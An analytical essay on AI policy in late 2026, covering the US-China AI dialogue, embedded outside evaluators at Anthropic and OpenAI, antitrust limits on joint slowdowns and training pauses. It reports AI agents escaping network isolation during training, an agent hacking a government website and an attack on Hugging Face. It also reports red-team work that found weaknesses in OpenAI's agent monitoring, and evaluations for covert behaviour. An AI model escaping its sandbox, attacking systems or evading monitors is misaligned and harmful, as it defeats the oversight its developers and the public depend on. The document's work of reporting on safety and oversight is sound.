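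Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, thought the two sides might start by agreeing on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model.

Earlier talks between the US and China about AI had achieved little. In May 2024 the Biden administration sent technical experts to Geneva, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Later that year Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI at that point, and adds that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president.

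### A new name for AI

On 22 September, two days before he received Xi, Trump spoke to the United Nations General Assembly. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot, *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He promised to watch the technology "through the Department of Justice" and not to stifle its growth (Rozen and Slattery, *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed*, 2026). He also announced that government documents would now call AI "super intelligence".

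Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the name was already a technical term. Researchers used it for a hypothetical future AI, and Trump was applying it to the chatbots people already had on their phones.

He made the change official on 29 September with an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

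In a 2020 law, Congress defined artificial intelligence roughly as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. If the adviser uses that definition for "super intelligence", the term will cover even spam filters. If the adviser adopts the researchers' meaning, the term will cover no existing product, and agencies will need another word for the ones they use. An executive order also can't change the wording of a statute, so "artificial intelligence" will stay in federal law until Congress replaces it.

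The new name could also confuse the debate about safety. When Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, he meant a future system, but an official used to the new name could think he meant Claude. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In the government's terms, that would be a demand to ban AI in general. Trump probably did not intend this. On 4 December he said he found "super" more accurate than "artificial".

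By then Trump had called people who avoided the new term "the enemy", but Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some of his own agencies were still writing "AI".

### The Washington summit

Early on 24 September, before the summit began, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet, quoted the post. By "it", Trump evidently meant the rules on AI rather than the technology itself. He named the Justice Department as the guardrail without mentioning any other, as he had in effect done at the UN.

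Xi's words that day do not fit the position Trump attributed to him. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Ten days earlier, Trump had credited Xi with a hands-off policy, also without citing any Chinese statement. But a government can endorse human control without slowing AI development, and Xi, like Trump, did not propose a limit on training or releasing models, so the two leaders differed more in tone than in what they offered to do.

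The White House published the results late on Friday, 25 September, in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit. The two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before, which may be why the White House called the meeting the "next" one rather than the first.

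The two governments' accounts of the talks broadly agree on substance. Both announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House called the technology "SI" and reported that the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Perhaps Beijing understood the agreement to cover only documents in English, or saw no reason to argue with Trump about his preferred term. The difference does no harm yet, because neither side has promised much about the technology. It could cause harm in a later agreement if American officials read a promise about "SI" as covering every chatbot while Chinese officials read it as covering only machines that nobody has built.

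Under the terms made public, the channel does not oblige either government to do anything. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is apt because the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not require anyone to call. A separate agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

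A similar duty for AI might require each government to warn the other within hours if an agent from one of its companies broke into computers in the other country. In the week of the summit, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into one of its government websites. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack, and a prompt warning might have stopped them from retaliating.

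Even a well-drafted duty would have two limits. First, China does not always answer. Its defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Second, Washington can pass on only what it knows, and no federal law made OpenAI report the July attack on Hugging Face. A channel with China would work much better if US law required companies to report such incidents, but Trump's opposition to new rules makes that less likely.

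### Policy at home after the summit

Three days after Xi left, Trump signed the renaming order and the accord with the AI companies. The companies voluntarily promised four layers of controls on frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a description of the promises as "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give them legal force. The summary in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", is fair as long as the promises lack that force.

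News broke on 4 October that Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). No one had been in sole charge of the framework for testing models in the summer, so a single leader could help. Trump's choice of the head of the intelligence agencies suggests that he saw AI largely as a matter of national security. The appointment does not give the government any new power over companies.

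None of these steps required developers to test a model or ask permission to release one. Compulsory licensing was still not an option. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* explains that both the June order and its May draft had ruled it out.

The administration did write new rules that constrained China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi again, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Amodei had specifically asked for the restriction on foreign data centers. He would not have liked the rest of the policy, since China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent said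 that China had ordered few of them.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

But Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. He gave no details, so he could have meant anything from a hotline to a treaty. China's account repeated Xi's September wording that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weaker source, has "minimum" instead of "joint" and adds that the leaders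 discussed superintelligence without defining it. If so, they had been using a shared term for two months, at least on the American side, without settling what it meant.

Bessent gave the most specific account the next day on CNBC. He counted an agreement on military AI among the trip's major achievements, but he described it in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

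These versions would have quite different effects. A warship's defensive gun can already fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot, because a person might be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid that. The third would allow it and also let AI choose every target in a campaign once a general had ordered the campaign. Armies would find the third version easy to accept, since no government is known to want a machine to start a war by itself.

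No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how it would work. By contrast, Biden's White House put the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons in writing the day he met Xi. Bessent was probably describing a real exchange, since China also spoke of human control, but without a text neither country could show that the other had broken the agreement.

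The agreement also recalls the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over lethal autonomous warfare. Nine months after Hegseth's ultimatum to the company, Bessent presented a limit on such warfare as a diplomatic success. Hegseth could consistently reply that he had objected to a supplier setting such limits, and that a president may set them. But that reply makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's concern was unreasonable.

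It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that the White House had promised by November. Bessent, who had led the preparations, was with Trump in Asia, but his remarks to CNBC, as Reuters reported them, did not mention such an exchange. Trump and Xi talked about AI within that time, but a conversation between presidents at a crowded summit is a poor substitute for a meeting where specialists work out how to define an incident.

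### Talks abroad and no new rules at home

Most of this fits with Trump's posts of 14 September better than it first appears. Someone can believe that an AI takeover is a hoax and still want a telephone line to Beijing in case hackers or a malfunctioning weapon cause a crisis. The Justice Department can prosecute an American company but has little power over a Chinese laboratory, so even a president who wants the department to be the only guardrail has a reason to talk to Xi. Trump's objection to "globalist" control need not rule out a bargain with Xi, because he could make and abandon it as he liked.

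"Joint guardrails" is harder to reconcile with his September claim that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. On 4 December he went a little further and said of the technology, "Sometimes it might be too super." He also said people had to be "a little bit careful with that". He did not withdraw the word "hoax" or propose a rule. A single offhand remark is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but it does suggest he was less certain than he sounded in his posts.

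For Amodei and Altman, the talks were a start on the easiest part of what they wanted. Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination, and the United States and China now had a dialogue in which it could happen. An understanding about military decisions is the kind of easy deal Amodei wanted to start with, though requiring a human to approve an attack would not delay the next frontier model. The announced results did not include limits on training, inspections, or the ban on AI-built biological weapons that he had suggested.

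The two governments also took up the issues in an unhelpful order. Triolo had expected them to start by defining a frontier model, but they started with a name for the whole technology. Any agreement to slow development would need a definition of frontier models, because inspectors have to know which training runs to count. Brookings lists other questions the dialogue would have to face, including open models and whether American chip controls are negotiable. The question about chip controls is probably the most difficult. Washington tightened them in the same week that it announced joint guardrails, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

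Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were the main unfinished business.

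## Mid-September to December: what the AI companies did next

Neither Trump's talks with Xi nor any American law limited the training of new models, so keeping the September promises was up to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both let in outside evaluators, on quite different terms. OpenAI also paused its most advanced training for about four weeks, in response to an accident, not to Amodei's essay.

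### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR the access Amodei had promised. Six METR staff received company hardware and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

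METR had worked under much weaker terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report.

Under the new terms, METR saw far more information than before, but Anthropic also redacted far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first result and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than "certain sensitive findings" suggests. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to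 disclose that this had happened, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Even so, the public learned that Anthropic had been less certain in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In August the company had said publicly that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's pace of improving its models on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled.

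Anthropic's August statement was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but "about two" would have told readers more. Amodei had admitted in September that Anthropic chose what to include in its reports and what to omit, and METR had now found an example. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

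The redactions make these judgments hard for anyone else to check. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. A government body with the right to see everything could judge which explanation fits each redaction.

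Cotra had argued in September for a stricter standard, under which other scientists could read an evaluator's report and judge the evidence themselves. They could then also see which evaluators do good work. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and publish only the verdict. Cotra accepted that some redactions were unavoidable, but when most of the best evidence is missing, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

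Some doubts about METR have weakened, but others remain. Gyges had said METR had too few staff, but in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It also disclosed two security incidents of its own earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believed that no sensitive information had been exposed, but a team that can see a company's most closely guarded systems is an attractive target.

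Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It gives these evaluators less access than it gives METR. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture sells services based on Claude, so its independence will be harder to demonstrate than METR's.

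### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took a month longer. On 16 November it named four outside groups as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The scheme mainly covers models in training and internal use, a sensible place to start after the July attack. The assessors may see model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, but each sees only what OpenAI agrees its project needs.

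| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything available to the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently |
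| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of selected internal tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; may publish results only on released models |

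OpenAI can ask all four to remove confidential information or delay publication. A delay can be reasonable. Computer security researchers, for example, commonly keep quiet about a flaw until the company has had time to fix it. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain its working conditions an essential part of the project.

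Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's "employee-like access", but OpenAI did not. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the company's assessors, says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

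Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said of interviews with employees, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people outside the list and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

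The July attack is a good test of these terms. In late May, an assessor who read Slack might have seen OpenAI staff discussing the first warning signs. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who wanted to raise them would have had to be on the list or accept the company's involvement. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the account, Apollo could have published only that OpenAI had declined, unless it found other evidence. Regulators would have learned something useful from that, but much less than from the facts themselves.

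Transluce's restriction on internal models is the most troubling, since it could learn that an unreleased model behaved like the one in July and be unable to publish the result. As a partial remedy, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI's management. Transluce can also appeal to that committee if it disagrees with the company about access or redactions.

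Outside testers can produce uncomfortable results even with a narrow assignment and no permanent place inside the company. In October, METR published a test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new weaknesses. In March, a METR employee had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in much the same way.

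Goodfire's position is different because its work is mostly technical help for OpenAI. Mowshowitz fairly compares this to contract work. He also passes on a report that Goodfire had turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which would make it hard to accuse the group of being for sale.

OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling its pledge in the White House accord of 29 September and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. The accord's signatories had agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept that pledge, but it has not yet kept Altman's promise.

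Google and SpaceXAI had not publicly announced anything comparable by early December. Both were represented at the lunch where the companies signed the accord, but they might be able to satisfy it with an ordinary outside auditor rather than evaluators embedded in the company. Hassabis had never promised embedded evaluators, and Musk's three words of agreement in September were not a clear promise to accept them.

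### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In his second step, Amodei asked competitors to agree on how fast they would advance. US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements, but they usually condemn a few kinds without weighing them, including deals between rivals to fix prices or restrict output. If the four companies agreed to hold back better models for six months, a court might well treat that as a restriction on output, because customers would be left with older models that no leading rival was free to improve on.

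Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the justices would not let competitors decide for themselves that competition was too dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to delay anti-pollution equipment, and the companies settled. That case is a close precedent for a joint slowdown in a technology, although the carmakers' equipment protected the public and the technology Amodei wants to delay may endanger it.

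Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Both were right, but about different activities. A company can slow its own training, let in evaluators and publish its safety methods without asking a competitor. Companies can usually also develop technical standards together, if they do not use them to shut out rivals. An agreement between competitors to limit the pace of development is much harder to defend.

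Private talks also carry some legal risk, even when they concern only safety. Cotra writes that sharing detailed information with competitors is very difficult "socially and legally", and that companies have tried exchanging evidence privately with little success. They learn about one another's safety work mainly from published papers and reports, which often lack the detail needed to copy a method. A waiver might help, but so would publishing more detail, which companies can do without anyone's permission.

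How much a waiver protected the companies would depend on its form. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can say they do not intend to sue over a particular arrangement, but customers can still bring their own antitrust suits and claim three times their losses. Congress can grant stronger protection, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements for national defense under government supervision. An agreement on AI safety might qualify if the administration wanted one, but Trump had called the danger a hoax.

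On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The claim looks weak on the public facts. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out a similar suit by telephone and internet subscribers, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, because companies can behave alike without having agreed to. The AI subscribers need facts that suggest an actual agreement, and Musk's "Dario is right" is weak evidence of one. Altman's "we will do the same" sounds more like accepting an offer, but he was talking about letting in evaluators, which does not reduce what a subscriber gets. The companies also kept releasing models. The case was less than three months old, too early for a ruling on whether the companies had broken the law. The suit may already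 have had an effect, because company lawyers will be more nervous about executives discussing speed with rivals while it is pending.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a good argument for this preference, since an exemption might shelter an ordinary cartel, while guidance could reassure companies about the many kinds of cooperation that are already legal. But guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and it probably could not make it legally safe for companies to agree on a speed limit. It would be better for Congress to set the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals.

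### Pauses and releases

OpenAI had already announced a slowdown before Amodei's essay. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety policy. Ten days later OpenAI began training a more powerful model, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra. Later tests or stronger safeguards may have justified the release, but the slowdown was short for such a serious warning.

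The longer pause began in late September, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. It had discovered that an agent system in training, which should have been cut off from the internet, had connected to another company's chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The restart covered internal use of the models and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

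OpenAI had left some connections open after July for logging, measurement and identity checks. During its security review, it used AI agents to attack these services, and the agents found flaws in almost all of them that allowed limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). The company repaired the flaws it could, told its suppliers about others and tightened its network. It is keeping frontier training offline until it decides that its safeguards are good enough.

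This was pacing in Amodei's sense, and it covered models used inside the company. But OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, and it acted only after a second escape within about two months.

By 25 September, Anthropic had reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra noted. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a training delay, which may have been the same slowdown or a later one. The table lists these steps beside the models the public could use. A blank means no clear record was found.

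| Company | Frontier models in public use | Delays and limits announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (METR summarized its pre-release tests on 22 September); Claude Fable 5.2 (public by early December) | Slower reinforcement learning (by 25 September); training delay (disclosed 30 November); 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build more capable ones (late November) |
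| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (both in use by November) | Training pause (late September to 23 October); no internet access during frontier training (since 23 October) |
| Google | Gemini 4 (public by early December) | |
| SpaceXAI | | |

The companies that had called for a slowdown kept releasing models. OpenAI had new versions in use within about three months of GPT-6 Astra, despite its pause. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

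However, release dates are poor evidence of how fast research is moving. A company may finish training a model months before releasing it, so a pause in October might not affect releases until 2027. Version numbers do not measure ability, and slower releases might mean only that a company was withholding more of its models.

A company can also slow down and still advance faster than it used to. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of its research, as METR's staff thought had roughly happened for some of Anthropic's work. If the company then stops for three months of the year, it still makes as much progress in the other nine as it used to make in 18. These numbers make it easy to believe Amodei's claim that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing.

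Outside measurements do not show an obvious slowdown either. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They found that the models were improving rapidly, but that the improvement was becoming harder to measure.

To tell whether the companies had slowed, outsiders would need the dates and sizes of training runs and regular test results for internal models. OpenAI took a useful step in November by releasing data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous, but if every company published its models' perplexity on the same text, outsiders could compare their progress more easily. Embedded evaluators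 could check the figures for unreleased models.

### The missing shared standard

By early December, the companies had not publicly agreed on common safety standards or a limit on speed. The White House accord came closest, but it left each company to decide how strict its controls should be. When NPR asked OpenAI about its assessor scheme, the company said no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Doing so would help readers compare evaluators' independence, but AEF-1 does not define when a model is safe enough.

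Cotra thinks the industry is not ready for such a definition. Companies have not agreed on how great the current risk of losing control is, what each is doing about it, or how well that works. None of them has published a set of safety claims that covers all the important questions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's scheme that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

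Companies can adopt some narrower rules without waiting for that science. OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier training is easy to understand, and an embedded evaluator could check a network far more easily than a model's intentions. Other companies could adopt the ban individually, so there would be no agreement for a subscriber to sue over. The ban would not by itself limit how fast models improve, and OpenAI's own agents had shown that a supposedly closed network can have many ways out. But it would address the failure behind both of OpenAI's escapes, and it would burden a careful company much less than a year's delay would.
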